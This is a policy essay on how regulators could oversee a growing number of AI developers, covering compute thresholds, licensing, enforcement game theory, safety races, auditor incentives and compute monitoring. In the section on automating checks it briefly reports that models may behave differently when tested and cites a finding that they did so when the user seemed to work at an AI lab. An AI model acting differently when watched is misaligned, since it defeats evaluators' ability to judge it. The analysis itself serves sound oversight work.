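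Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold works badly for the removal of safeguards. Suppose a model cost $100 million to train and someone removes its safeguards for $5,000. If cost is proportional to compute, that person would have to spend about $33 million to become a provider, over 6,000 times as much. Several organisations could also modify a model in turn, each adding 30% of the original compute. After four rounds, they would have more than doubled the total compute without any of them crossing the threshold. The Commission assesses significant changes case by case, so it could perhaps treat a small but dangerous modification as an exception, but it would still have to find the person responsible.

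### Training spread across many sites

Regulators could more easily find the few organisations that train large models if training always took place in enormous data centres. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, calls this assumption the "Big Compute" paradigm and expects it to weaken. He argues that smaller models will be easier to hide from a government that monitors computing power, especially if developers divide the training among many sites.

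Dividing a training run among many sites would make it much less conspicuous. If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations would need roughly 29,000 chips for 100 days. One building with that many chips uses as much electricity as a town. Twenty sites would need only about 1,450 chips each, though someone would still have to buy or rent all the chips.

Moving data between the sites is the main technical obstacle. If each site keeps a full copy of a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an uncompressed update is 5.6 terabytes. Sending one update over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take about 75 minutes, so sending 10,000 would take about 520 days and sending 500 would take about 26 days. The method therefore depends on whether the sites can work separately for long periods, or compress what they send, without making the model much worse.

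Kembery anticipated a change and didn't report any discovered hidden models, so his argument is better evidence that secret training could become possible than that it happens now. Dividing a training run makes a breach harder to notice, but it doesn't change the developer's duties in Illinois, where the threshold applies to the model's total compute. Releasing the weights reveals that the model exists, but regulators may find out too late for an audit before release.

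### Whether governments could enforce a licence

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think that attempts to control who builds powerful models will fail. In 2023, they argued against letting only licensed companies train state-of-the-art models in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published by AI as Normal Technology. A malicious developer would not apply for a licence, they wrote, so the government would have to look for unlicensed training in data centres. As training gets cheaper, the search would have to cover smaller computers in more countries. Eventually it would require extreme surveillance and unprecedented international cooperation.

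Kapoor and Narayanan's main example was Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models. Its developer had trained it on 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At $1.44 an hour, the lowest rental price Kapoor and Narayanan found, that would cost roughly $800,000. Several groups had also published their code and training methods, so a newcomer didn't have to invent much. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that licensing would help for a few years at most, after which too many actors could afford to build a model with a given capability for anyone to police them.

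They also worried that, in the meantime, licensing would concentrate the industry in a few companies, whose lobbying they saw as a form of regulatory capture. If thousands of products relied on one company's model, a single flaw could affect them all. They preferred to have academics, companies and non-profits develop and evaluate models openly. The assessments of GLM-5.3 are a decent example of this kind of evaluation, but they also show how dangerous an open model can be by the time evaluators test it.

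One reply is that governments don't have to find everyone who modifies or uses an open-weight model. Even with published methods, the strongest of these models still come from a few well-known companies. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters is also too big for most people to run at home, so they rely on hosting companies, which run models for customers on rented computers. A government could require these hosts and model repositories to refuse any large model that lacked an audit. It could then reach many modifiers and users through perhaps a few dozen companies.

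This reply is persuasive for the newest models, but only for a while. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. If that still holds, and open models trail the frontier by three to seven months, hosts are a useful point of control for roughly five to nine months per capability. After that, people can run an equivalent model at home, so Kapoor and Narayanan's argument applies fully, and their estimate of a few years looks too long.

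A government can know who a developer is and still be unable to make it comply. Zhipu trained and released GLM-5.3 while on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to it. American and European regulators have more influence over hosts and business customers in their own markets. A rule on hosting could protect much ordinary commercial use, where companies want to stay within the law. It would do less to stop criminals, who could use a host abroad or run a copy themselves if they had the equipment.

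Kapoor and Narayanan's argument weakens the case for licensing more than the case for audits, because auditing a willing developer can be useful even if others avoid being audited. For dangers that a closed developer can contain, such as a fault in its own product, auditing 19 developers out of 20 gives most of the benefit of auditing them all. But if the twentieth developer releases the weights of a model that can help someone build a biological weapon, anyone can get the model, and the other 19 audits do nothing to prevent that.

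Suppose each developer has a 5% chance in a given year of releasing such a model. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of n developers does so is

1 − 0.95^n

which is 26% for six developers and 64% for twenty. Audits before release could lower the 5%, but only for the developers that have them. For this kind of danger, coverage of 95% could be a poor result, and the missing developer is quite likely to be in a country whose government has not agreed to the audits.

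The Chinese government's position on open models is especially important. The House Homeland Security Committee says that China has promoted open-source AI to gain international influence, but that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If it imposed those restrictions, fewer of the strongest models would be available to download, regardless of what Illinois or the EU required of their developers.

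## Whether developers keep complying when only some are inspected

The fourth premise of the argument about numbers, that lower coverage weakens compliance, doesn't hold for every fall in coverage, because a developer facing a large enough penalty may comply even if an inspection is unlikely. How far coverage can fall before developers start breaking the rules depends mostly on how the penalty compares with what they gain by cheating.

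### The basic condition

Consider a regulator with a yearly budget B that inspects developers at random, at a cost of c per inspection. With N developers, each one's chance of an inspection in a given year is

B / (cN)

or 100% if the budget covers everyone. A developer gains g by breaking the rules, perhaps by skipping safety tests to release a model sooner, and pays a penalty F if an inspector comes. It complies if the gain is no more than the expected penalty:

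g ≤ (B / (cN)) × F

Rearranging this gives the largest number of developers that the budget can keep in line:

N* = BF / (cg)

If the budget is $100 million and an inspection costs $5 million, the regulator can carry out 20 inspections a year. If the penalty is $50 million and the gain from not complying is $20 million, developers comply as long as their chance of an inspection is at least 40%. Twenty inspections can give at most 50 developers that chance, so N* is 50.

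| Developers | Chance of inspection | Expected penalty | Who complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | $50 million | Everyone |
| 20 | 100% | $50 million | Everyone |
| 50 | 40% | $20 million | Everyone, but only just |
| 51 | 39% | $19.6 million | Nobody |
| 100 | 20% | $10 million | Nobody |

In this example, coverage falls from 100% to 40% without a single violation. When one more developer arrives, all 51 stand to gain by cheating. So the premise holds only once coverage drops below 40%, and a regulator who watched only the compliance rate would get no warning of the change.

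Doubling either the budget or the penalty doubles N*. Raising the penalty looks like the easiest way to cope with more developers, because legislators can do it much faster than anyone can train auditors. But the formula only works if the penalty is at least as large as the gain. The $1 million maximum for a first violation in the Senate-passed Illinois text wouldn't deter a developer that stood to gain $20 million, even if it was certain to be caught. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover is $300 million for a company with $10 billion in turnover. If the European Commission imposed fines of that size, coverage of 7% would be enough, and N* would be 300.

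Besides any fine, a developer could lose customers or government contracts if a published audit reports a material deviation. For a large company, this might matter much more than $1 million, but the loss is hard to estimate and depends on whether customers care.

### Weak audits, small companies and unequal gains

The calculation so far assumes that an inspector always finds a violation. If an inspection finds it only with probability d, the limit becomes

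N* = dBF / (cg)

and inspectors who miss half of all violations can keep only 25 developers in line instead of 50.

A regulator with a fixed budget has to trade off the depth of inspections against their number. Suppose there are 45 developers, and a deep inspection costs $5 million and finds 90% of violations, while a shallow one costs $1 million and finds 15%. If the regulator can afford 20 deep inspections, all 45 developers comply, because the expected penalty (20/45 × 90% × $50 million = $20 million) just equals the gain from violating. The regulator could instead inspect all 45 at the shallow level and have more than half its budget left over, but the expected penalty would then be only $7.5 million, and no developer would comply. Illinois could end up with this second outcome if a shortage of auditors made its yearly audits shallower.

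A developer also can't pay more than it has. If a start-up's assets are worth $10 million, a fine of $50 million deters it no more than a fine of $10 million, and neither outweighs a gain of $20 million. This problem probably grows with the number of developers, because later entrants tend to be smaller. A regulator could instead threaten to take the product off the market, as the European Commission can. That would deter a start-up with good prospects, but not one that expects to run out of money unless its next model succeeds.

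Relaxing the assumption that all developers are alike removes the sudden collapse. Suppose their gains from cheating are spread evenly between zero and $40 million, so that the average is still $20 million. Developers with small gains comply and those with large gains don't. The share that complies is the expected penalty divided by $40 million, and multiplying this by N gives

N × (BF / (cN)) / $40 million = BF / (c × $40 million) = 25

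for any N of at least 25. The budget keeps 25 developers in line, however many there are. With 50 developers the other 25 cheat, and with 100 developers 75 do. Violations start earlier than in the first version, at 26 developers instead of 51, but they build up gradually, so the regulator has some time to notice and respond.

### How violations spread

In these examples, one developer's cheating doesn't change another's risk of punishment. In practice it may, because a regulator has to investigate and penalise each violation and can handle only a limited number at once. *When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman, 2005), a US Justice Department-funded study of crime control, argues that common offences can overwhelm the authorities. Each offender's risk of punishment falls as more people offend, and the lower risk keeps the offence common.

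Kleiman later worked out the theory with Beau Kilmer, and *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009) gives his own short example. Al and Bob must each either pay $10 to follow a rule or risk a $15 penalty, and the authorities can punish only one person per round. If Bob complies, Al is certain to be punished for cheating, so he complies too. If Bob cheats, Al has a one-in-two chance of being punished for cheating, an expected penalty of $7.50, so he is better off cheating. The same is true for Bob, so if Al moves first, he knows Bob will do whatever he does. Both of them then cheat, because Al expects to lose $7.50 that way instead of $10.

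The same reasoning applies to AI developers if enforcement is limited by the number of cases a regulator can pursue. Suppose, as before, that the penalty is $50 million and the gain from cheating is $20 million. Audits reveal every violation, but the regulator's lawyers can bring only four cases a year. With six developers, even if all of them cheat, each faces a two-thirds chance of a case and an expected penalty of $33 million. That exceeds the gain from cheating, so developers would return to complying after a year of widespread violations.

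With twenty developers, full compliance and universal cheating are both stable. If everyone complies, a developer that started cheating would be certain to face a case, so none does. If everyone cheats, each has a one in five chance of a case and an expected penalty of only $10 million, so nobody has a reason to stop. The tipping point is ten violators, because an eleventh would face an expected penalty of about $18 million and would gain by cheating.

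This is a more worrying version of the fourth premise. Going from six developers to twenty makes widespread cheating possible and hard to reverse, even though it doesn't make anyone break the rules. If half the industry ignored a new law in its first year, perhaps because the standards were unclear, compliance might never recover without extra help.

The help could be temporary. If the regulator could bring eight cases a year instead of four, the expected penalty would reach $20 million even with everyone cheating, and developers would start to comply. After that, four cases a year would again be enough. *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* (Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman, 2016) finds that when the rewards of illegal trade are rising, enforcement has more effect before the market has grown. This is a reason to build a record of prompt penalties while there are only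 a handful of AI developers.

### Concentrating inspections

A regulator with a fixed budget can also deter more violations by concentrating its inspections on one group. *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort* (Lando and Shavell, 2002) gives a tax example. Each taxpayer can gain $100 by making a false claim, and the penalty is $1,000. The tax authority has enough staff to audit 6% of taxpayers. If it spreads its audits evenly, the expected penalty is $60 and everyone cheats. If it announces that it will audit only people whose names begin with A to M, at a rate of 12%, their expected penalty is $120 and they stop. The other half of the population still cheats, as it would have under even auditing.

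In the AI example, choosing whom to inspect at random from all 100 developers deters nobody. If the regulator instead named 50 developers and chose only from those, each would have a 40% chance of being inspected and all 50 would comply. Compliance would then fall gradually as the number of developers grew, from 100% at 50 developers to 50% at 100, instead of dropping to zero at 51.

Lando and Shavell prove that when resources are below a critical level, the best policy is often to concentrate all of them on one group. More than two levels of inspection are never necessary. Concentrating inspections has a large advantage when most developers would gain a similar amount by breaking the rules, because the regulator can then push the expected penalty just above that gain. If gains are spread evenly across a range, as in the version where 25 developers always complied, concentrating inspections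 doesn't raise the number who comply.

The policy can also fail for practical reasons. Developers have to know who is on the list, or the threat of inspection won't deter them. They must also be unable to leave the group easily. People won't change their surnames to avoid a tax audit, but a company might split in two or move a project abroad. And concentrating inspections on one group has no advantage if the regulator can hire more inspectors at a constant cost, because it is then worth inspecting every group at the same level. Lando and Shavell think the cost often isn't constant in the short run because new staff need training, as AI auditors do.

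Kleiman's version is more ambitious because it eventually gets everyone to comply. The authorities rank Al above Bob and announce that if both cheat, they will punish Al. Al therefore complies, and Bob, now the only possible target, complies too. Nobody has to be punished, and in theory this works for a list of any length. In the example with twenty developers and four cases a year, the regulator could publish a ranking and promise to pursue the four highest-ranked violators. The developer at the top would stop cheating, then the next, and so on down the list.

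The ranking works only if the regulator can see violations without inspecting for them. If the regulator is short of lawyers, each developer that starts complying frees a lawyer to pursue someone else. Auditors aren't freed in this way, because an auditor who leaves a compliant developer no longer knows whether it is still complying. AI oversight seems likely to run short of auditors first. The ranking would therefore help most with duties that anyone can check from outside, such as publishing a safety framework, and least with what a company does during training.

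The Volokh Conspiracy cites a probation programme and a crackdown on a local drug market as evidence that such schemes can work. In both settings the authorities could act quickly. But a case against a large AI company could last for years, and the company's lawyers would still be working on it long after the company had changed its behaviour.

### When one failure is enough

All of these policies aim to raise the share of developers that comply. For ordinary harms this is a sensible goal, since twice as many violations do roughly twice as much damage. It is the wrong goal if a single failure could be catastrophic, such as the theft of a model that can help make a biological weapon. What matters then, as with dangerous open-weight releases, is the chance that at least one of n developers fails:

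1 − (1 − q)^n

where q is each developer's chance of a serious lapse in a year, again assuming that the lapses are independent. If q is 2%, the chance of at least one lapse is 11% for six developers, 33% for twenty and 64% for fifty. The average developer is equally careful in all three cases, with a 98% chance of getting through the year without a serious lapse.

To keep the overall chance of a lapse at 11% with fifty developers, each would have to reduce its own chance from 2% to about 0.24%. As the number of developers grows, each has to become safer roughly in proportion, even if all of them comply perfectly with the existing rules.

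Concentrating inspections also looks less attractive by this measure. Suppose a developer that follows the rules has a 0.1% chance of a catastrophic failure in a year and one that breaks them has a 1% chance. If none of 100 developers complies, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63%. If the regulator concentrates on half of them and all of those comply, the chance falls to 42%. If all 100 complied, it would be 10%. Concentrating inspections doubles the reach of a tax authority, but here it leaves most of the avoidable risk in place, because that risk comes from the developers the regulator ignores. A regulator could do better by concentrating on the developers whose failures would be worst, if it can tell which they are.

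Two things could make the figures less alarming. First, a serious lapse usually won't lead to disaster. If one in a hundred does, a 2% annual chance of a lapse means a 0.02% annual chance of disaster per developer, or about 1% across fifty developers. Second, lapses may be connected, for example if developers all rely on the same faulty test. This lowers the chance of at least one failure in a given year, but several developers could then fail at once.

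### Races between developers

The gain from cheating has been a fixed number so far, but it probably depends on the competition. Researchers have studied this with evolutionary game theory, in which simulated players tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models teams racing through many steps of development towards a large prize. At each step, a team either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them and works s times as fast. A team that always skips them has a probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. At each step, others may also discover that it skipped precautions, and it then loses its earnings from that step.

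In Han and colleagues' model, some teams are always safe, some never are, and others start out safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous step. They found very different results for short races, where the prize is worth far more than the earnings along the way, and long races, where the prize is too distant to matter much.

In a short race between two teams, both would earn more on average if everyone took precautions whenever

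p_r > 1 − 1/s

but safe behaviour spreads through the population only if

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast and the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%, unsafe behaviour takes over even though the teams would all do better if they were safe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone.

The zone grows with the number of teams. The first threshold stays where it is, but with N teams the second one becomes

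p_r > 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s)

where H_N is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/N. For five teams it is 94%, and the formula gives 95% for six and 99% for twenty. A larger field is more likely to include at least one team that skips precautions, and that team will win. This supports the fourth premise, but through competition instead of thin coverage. Extra developers could weaken compliance even if the number of inspectors kept pace with them.

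The chance of discovery does not appear in any of these thresholds. In a short race, losing one step's earnings is trivial next to the prize, so better detection changes almost nothing. A $1 million fine for a $20 million gain fails to deter for the same reason. In a long race, steady earnings matter more, and a high chance of discovery does keep teams acting safely. Whether inspections deter AI companies may therefore depend on whether their executives think they are close to a decisive lead.

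The model is seriously limited as a guide to policy because it counts only what the teams earn and leaves out people who would suffer from the disaster without sharing in the prize. As a result, unsafe development comes out as better for everyone when the risk of disaster is below 33%. Han and colleagues also explain that they used a model because there was not enough data on the AI race, so the thresholds are not estimates of anything real, and the direction of the effect seems more believable than its size.

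### How to reward auditors

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) adds auditors to this kind of race, with 50 auditors and 50 developers. A good auditor detects 60% of unsafe developers and a bad one detects none, but good auditing costs more, and the government can't tell which auditors are good. Developers can see how good their auditor is before they decide how to behave.

In the model, paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch fails completely. When developers see a good auditor, they behave safely, so the auditor catches nobody and earns no bounty. Auditors then learn to save money by auditing badly, and developers go back to being unsafe. A reputation system that favoured auditors with many catches could have the same effect.

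Bova's alternative is to pay every auditor and take the money back if the government discovers unsafe behaviour that the auditor missed. An auditor who deters violations then keeps the full payment. As long as the payment is larger than the extra cost of doing good work, many auditors do it and unsafe behaviour becomes less common, though it does not disappear. Adding bounties makes the scheme worse: it still works if they make up 10% of the incentives but fails at 20%.

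The scheme works less well with 10 developers than with 50. In this model, the number of developers affects only how they learn from one another, and their behaviour is more erratic in a small group. The result does not show that oversight gets easier as developers multiply, because the model does not change how hard developers compete or how thinly auditors are spread as the number grows.

The scheme also relies on the government to find violations that auditors missed, which Bova says requires a strong capacity to monitor AI companies independently. If the government rarely found them, auditors could do poor work and keep the money. More developers would mean more incidents to investigate, so paying auditors well moves some of the work back to public staff, whoever pays for the audits.

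### When users do the checking

Users, as well as auditors, can check on a developer. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models repeated interactions between developers and users. Developers choose whether to make safe or unsafe systems. Users choose whether to adopt a system and how often to spend resources on checking it. Some users always adopt without checking, some check every time, and some check less often once a developer has behaved well for several rounds. Bashir and colleagues define trust as this reduction in checking.

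In the model, users end up refusing unsafe systems, widely adopting them, or widely adopting safe ones. The last outcome arises when the penalty for unsafe systems exceeds the extra cost of making them safe and users can still afford to check occasionally.

Whether developers comply depends heavily on how much it costs users to check them. In one set of simulations, safety costs a developer 0.5, the penalty for an unsafe system is only 0.1, and a safe system is worth 4 to its user. When checking costs little, developers quickly become safe despite the weak penalty, because users who check will leave unsafe developers. When checking costs 0.5, behaviour cycles. Users stop checking because developers are behaving well, developers start to cut corners, and users start checking again. When checking costs 1, users mostly stop checking, developers exploit them, and users eventually stop using the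 technology.

The cycles are a warning for regulators, because a few years of good audit results could persuade a government to cut inspections, and the effect on developers' behaviour might not show until later. But users in this model can discover a problem by looking for it and, unlike auditors, can stop buying. In practice, a business can check whether a chatbot gives its customers accurate answers, but it can't easily tell whether the developer protects its weights from theft, and it may not suffer directly if the developer doesn't. So easy checks by users could relieve auditors of some ordinary product testing, without doing much about catastrophic risks. Bashir and colleagues also do not vary the number of developers.

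### Developers outside the regime

A developer that wants to avoid inspections can also stay out of the regime altogether. It might refuse to join a voluntary scheme or stop selling in places that require audits. Let L be what it would lose by staying out, mainly customers and the cost of moving, and let a be the cost of taking part, including audit fees and delays. A developer that would otherwise comply leaves if

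L < g + a

The penalty F is missing from this condition. Raising fines makes cheating less attractive but does nothing to make compliance more attractive than leaving.

When the gain is $20 million and taking part costs $5 million, a developer stays only if leaving would cost it at least $25 million. Large markets are therefore better able to keep developers in. Giving up every customer in the European Union would cost most big developers far more than $25 million, while giving up a single American state might not. If the rules apply to anyone who sells in a market, a developer can't avoid them by moving its head office. Developers that give their weights away have fewer sales to lose, so the threat of losing market access has less effect on them.

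Each departure has two opposite effects on the developers that remain. There are fewer of them to inspect, so each is inspected more often. But they now compete with a rival that doesn't bear their costs, which increases the temptation to cut corners. If u developers are outside the regime and each one adds h to the gain from cheating, those inside comply as long as

g + hu ≤ BF / (c(N − u))

while the budget is too small to inspect all of them. Take 40 developers and the earlier budget and penalty. If each outsider adds $1 million to the gain, the regime holds even with 20 outside it. At that point the regulator can inspect all of the 20 that remain, and the $50 million penalty exceeds the gain of $40 million. If each outsider adds $2 million, the regime survives three departures but not a fourth. With four outside, the expected penalty for the other 36 is $27.8 million and the gain from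 cheating is $28 million.

Participation could affect compliance as much as the inspection budget does, depending on how much developers worry about the particular rivals that stay out. Six small companies outside the regime might make no difference to a market leader, while a single close competitor could. Some of the companies outside the White House accord compete directly with its signatories.

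One response is to let developers make promises that depend on what their rivals do. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) add such promises to the two-team race in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Before the race, each team can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. A team that breaks its promise is slowed down as a punishment. A team that never promised can skip precautions without punishment, but a rival that would have been safe under an agreement will then usually skip them too. Refusing to commit therefore no longer lets a team gain an advantage by racing against a slower, safer opponent.

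In the dilemma zone, this produced more safe behaviour than punishment alone. It also didn't slow down teams in low-risk races, whereas punishing everyone who skips precautions does. The result is encouraging for voluntary schemes that penalise members for breaking their word, but it is much less clear that it would carry over to a large group. Two teams can watch each other, but if twenty developers made a pact that required everyone's agreement, one refusal would release the other nineteen. A pact that allowed for a few refusals would be less likely to collapse, though its members would have to accept some competition from outsiders.

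Governments face a similar choice about whether to enforce audits. Bova warns that large economies are unlikely to enforce rules that put them at a disadvantage to their rivals, and that some countries may see the risks differently and require no audits at all. He also suggests that a government could promise strict auditing provided that others do the same. Such a promise is easier to keep if each country can verify the others' audits. A country with only one or two developers would probably be the least willing to make it, since that country would gain the most from not auditing while others do.

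## Ways to oversee more developers at lower cost

A full yearly programme of audits and evaluations would take 100 person-years for twenty developers and 1,000 for two hundred, at the 5 person-years per developer assumed earlier. Regulators could avoid much of this work by examining fewer developers or examining them less often. They could also pass some of it to software, cloud companies, other governments or private firms. All of these methods leave some developers with less scrutiny, so how well they work depends largely on which developers those are.

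### Narrowing the scope

A threshold set relative to the largest training run would keep the cost of audits roughly flat, because forecasters expect about the same number of models to exceed it each year. But it would be awkward to write into law. A regulator would need to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret. A developer starting a six-month run couldn't be sure of its duties at the end, because a rival might raise the threshold in the meantime. A market leader could free its competitors from oversight by training a bigger model. Setting the threshold once a year would make it more predictable, but would still exempt developers whose models were dangerous but no longer among the largest.

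*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies instead of models. Its sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ball and Ramakrishnan distrust compute thresholds partly because of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which gives better answers when it uses more computing power on each question. The smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

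Training compute is also hard to define. A law has to specify whether to count work repeated after a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, computing power used to produce artificial training data, and learning that continues after a model's release. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that different states may answer these questions differently and that companies may exploit the gaps. They are also doubtful about a trigger based on dangerous capabilities, because a developer could stay out of scope by not looking for them. This is a problem for any scope defined by capability, even though capability fits the danger better than spending does.

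Rules for a whole company can also cover risks that don't come from any single model, such as poor vetting of staff or careless handling of a valuable algorithm. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, whose products can suddenly become risky if the bank's processes fail. A medicine that has already shipped usually doesn't become risky when its manufacturer's processes fail.

They estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers, few enough for deep yearly audits. But a $1 billion threshold will become outdated as spending grows. Anthropic already spends almost ten times that in a quarter. In the earlier illustration of what developers can afford (with a = 0.5), if every developer's budget rose tenfold, about three times as many would exceed a fixed dollar threshold. Legislators could instead tie the threshold to the largest spender's budget, which would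 keep the number of developers above it steady if all budgets grew at the same rate.

Either version would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. A partial remedy would be to keep the expensive audits for the developers that spend the most, and to test every widely used model for a short, fixed list of dangers, such as help with biological weapons. A regulator could run these tests on open-weight models without the developer's cooperation.

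### Inspecting in tiers

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, inspects the firms that audit listed companies. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years. The PCAOB checks how well each firm did a selection of its audits, without repeating them.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government approval of its standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Copying the PCAOB's tiers exactly would only save money on supervising auditors, which is probably a small part of the total while a few firms do all the work. Applying the tiers to developers would save much more. If k of n developers have an audit every year and the rest have one every three years, the number of audits a year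 is

k + (n − k) / 3

With six developers in the top tier, this comes to about 11 audits a year for twenty developers and 71 for two hundred. The saving can approach two-thirds but not exceed it, because each developer added to the lower tier adds a third of an audit a year.

Less frequent audits also deter less cheating. If a lower-tier developer has a one-in-three chance of an audit each year and the penalty is $50 million, the expected penalty is $16.7 million, which is less than the $20 million gain from cheating in the earlier example. A $60 million penalty would be just enough to offset the gain. Alternatively, each audit could cover the whole period since the last one, with a separate penalty for each year's violation. Developers would then have to keep their records until the next audit.

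A look-back finds problems after the fact, though, and AI can change a lot in three years. A lower-tier developer could build and release a model with a dangerous capability long before its next audit. A major release could move a developer up a tier immediately, but someone would have to notice the release and judge its importance.

The right way to sort developers into tiers is also unclear. Counting clients makes sense in accounting, where a careless firm with many clients can mislead many investors. But sorting AI developers by number of users would put a laboratory with no customers in the bottom tier, even if its model were skilled in virology.

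### Automating the checks

Software can query a developer's model every day, compare the answers with last week's and alert an auditor when something changes. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching explicit conditions to each audit finding, so that the finding lapses automatically when those conditions no longer hold. They also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to show an auditor directly. These methods mainly reduce the cost of monitoring and release reviews, because adding another developer is fairly cheap once the software exists.

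Access to models could also become cheaper. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that lets an evaluator test a developer's model without seeing the model or revealing the test. Both parties agree on the code that runs the test and learn only the result. The board cautions that this is unlikely to protect secrets from every government.

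Automating a bad test doesn't fix it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models and that the results have unreported uncertainty. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Transluce found that they behaved differently when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. Automated tests may be particularly easy to recognise because they ask thousands of similar questions in similar ways.

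Suppose a regulator screens 100 developers with software and sends human auditors only to those the software flags. Ten of the developers have a serious fault, and the software wrongly flags 10% of the other 90. It detects 80% of the faults in the first column below, but only 40% in the second, where models behave well during tests.

| | 80% detection | 40% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty developers flagged | 8 | 4 |
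| Sound developers flagged by mistake | 9 | 9 |
| Human audits needed | 17 | 13 |
| Faulty developers missed | 2 | 6 |

With the lower detection rate, the software misses three times as many faulty developers, but the auditors have less work because it flags fewer developers. A regulator who saw only the number of flags might conclude that the industry had improved. Random human audits would be a useful safeguard. If auditors also visited ten of the 87 unflagged developers, chosen at random, they would have a 53% chance of reaching at least one of the six faulty developers the software missed.

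Many of the models best able to do this work come from the companies under audit. An auditor who used a developer's own model to check that developer would not be fully independent, and if every auditor used the same model, they would tend to miss the same problems. For some time, people will probably still interview staff and judge whether safeguards are adequate, so automation is likely to save least on the deep audit of an organisation.

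### Watching chips and cloud providers

However many developers there are, most of them need chips from the same few sources. TSMC manufactures about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. The board describes a scheme in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. A cloud company would check for that notice before providing the chips, much as banks check customers' identities to prevent money laundering.

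The scheme would mainly reduce the cost of finding developers who don't come forward. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that compute suits this purpose better than data or algorithms because large clusters of chips use a lot of power and are hard to hide, suppliers can withhold them, and regulators can measure them. It also discusses an international register of chips and ways to monitor a data centre's work without exposing private information. But knowing who is training a large model doesn't show whether they are doing it safely, so someone still has to audit them.

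The board considers the notification scheme technically feasible. Building checks into the chips themselves is much harder, and the expert estimates the board cites range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that countries can't yet verify one another's compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes needs special monitoring hardware and a data centre that all sides have verified. They deliberately assume that developers can divide training among many sites with little loss of efficiency, so the monitoring has to cover small data centres too.

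Gains in algorithmic efficiency weaken this approach. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. On the earlier assumptions about chip speed, a 100-day run would shrink over those two years from roughly 29,000 chips to 800, which is much easier to miss among a large cloud company's customers. The regulator would miss the run unless it lowered the reporting threshold, and lowering it to keep up might leave six times as many runs to check after two years, assuming run sizes are distributed like the budgets in the earlier illustration.

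Some developers would escape independent oversight for other reasons. Google runs its own data centres, so it would be reporting on itself. Others could rent computing power in a country outside the scheme, as the board acknowledges. Removing an open-weight model's safeguards takes too little computing power to reach any sensible threshold, and Sastry and colleagues recommend against regulating small-scale computing.

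### Certifying countries

In 2023, the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries' oversight of civilian AI instead of certifying individual developers. Certified countries could refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified ones and stop exporting specialised chips to them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions the similar incentive of reserving large-scale compute for certified developers from participating countries.

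The organisation's workload would depend mostly on the number of countries, which changes far less than the number of developers. If two hundred developers worked in ten countries, the organisation would review ten national systems. Each country would still have to audit its own developers, so the main saving would come from avoiding duplicate audits. A developer that sold its model in all ten countries could have one audit that they all accepted instead of ten separate ones.

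A country might try to attract developers by auditing them gently. The organisation could detect this only by rechecking some audits, and governments may refuse the access it needs. Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the openness that proves a country's compliance also makes its government feel less secure. Until countries can verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, a certificate would mostly show that a country had suitable laws and institutions.

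Membership is the larger problem. If China did not join, the scheme would not cover the developers of most leading open-weight models, and import restrictions would do little to stop people from downloading the weights for free.

### Private regulators and insurers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators and hold them accountable for safety standards, and AI developers have to buy oversight from one of them. In the leading versions, the government chooses the safety outcomes and the private regulators compete to certify developers. The government might then supervise five regulators instead of two hundred developers.

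Connecticut has taken the idea further than any other American state, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Its pilot programme can approve up to five IVOs, whose certification would help a developer in court without fully shielding it from liability. California's SB 813 would have offered a shield from tort claims (lawsuits over harm), but it failed this session.

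The essay's main objection is that developers would typically choose and pay their own certifier. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, would remove much of the incentive to be lenient. But it would also weaken the competition that is supposed to lead private regulators to develop better methods, because they couldn't win clients by doing the job well. A government could still revoke the licences of the worst regulators, but it would need enough skilled staff to identify them.

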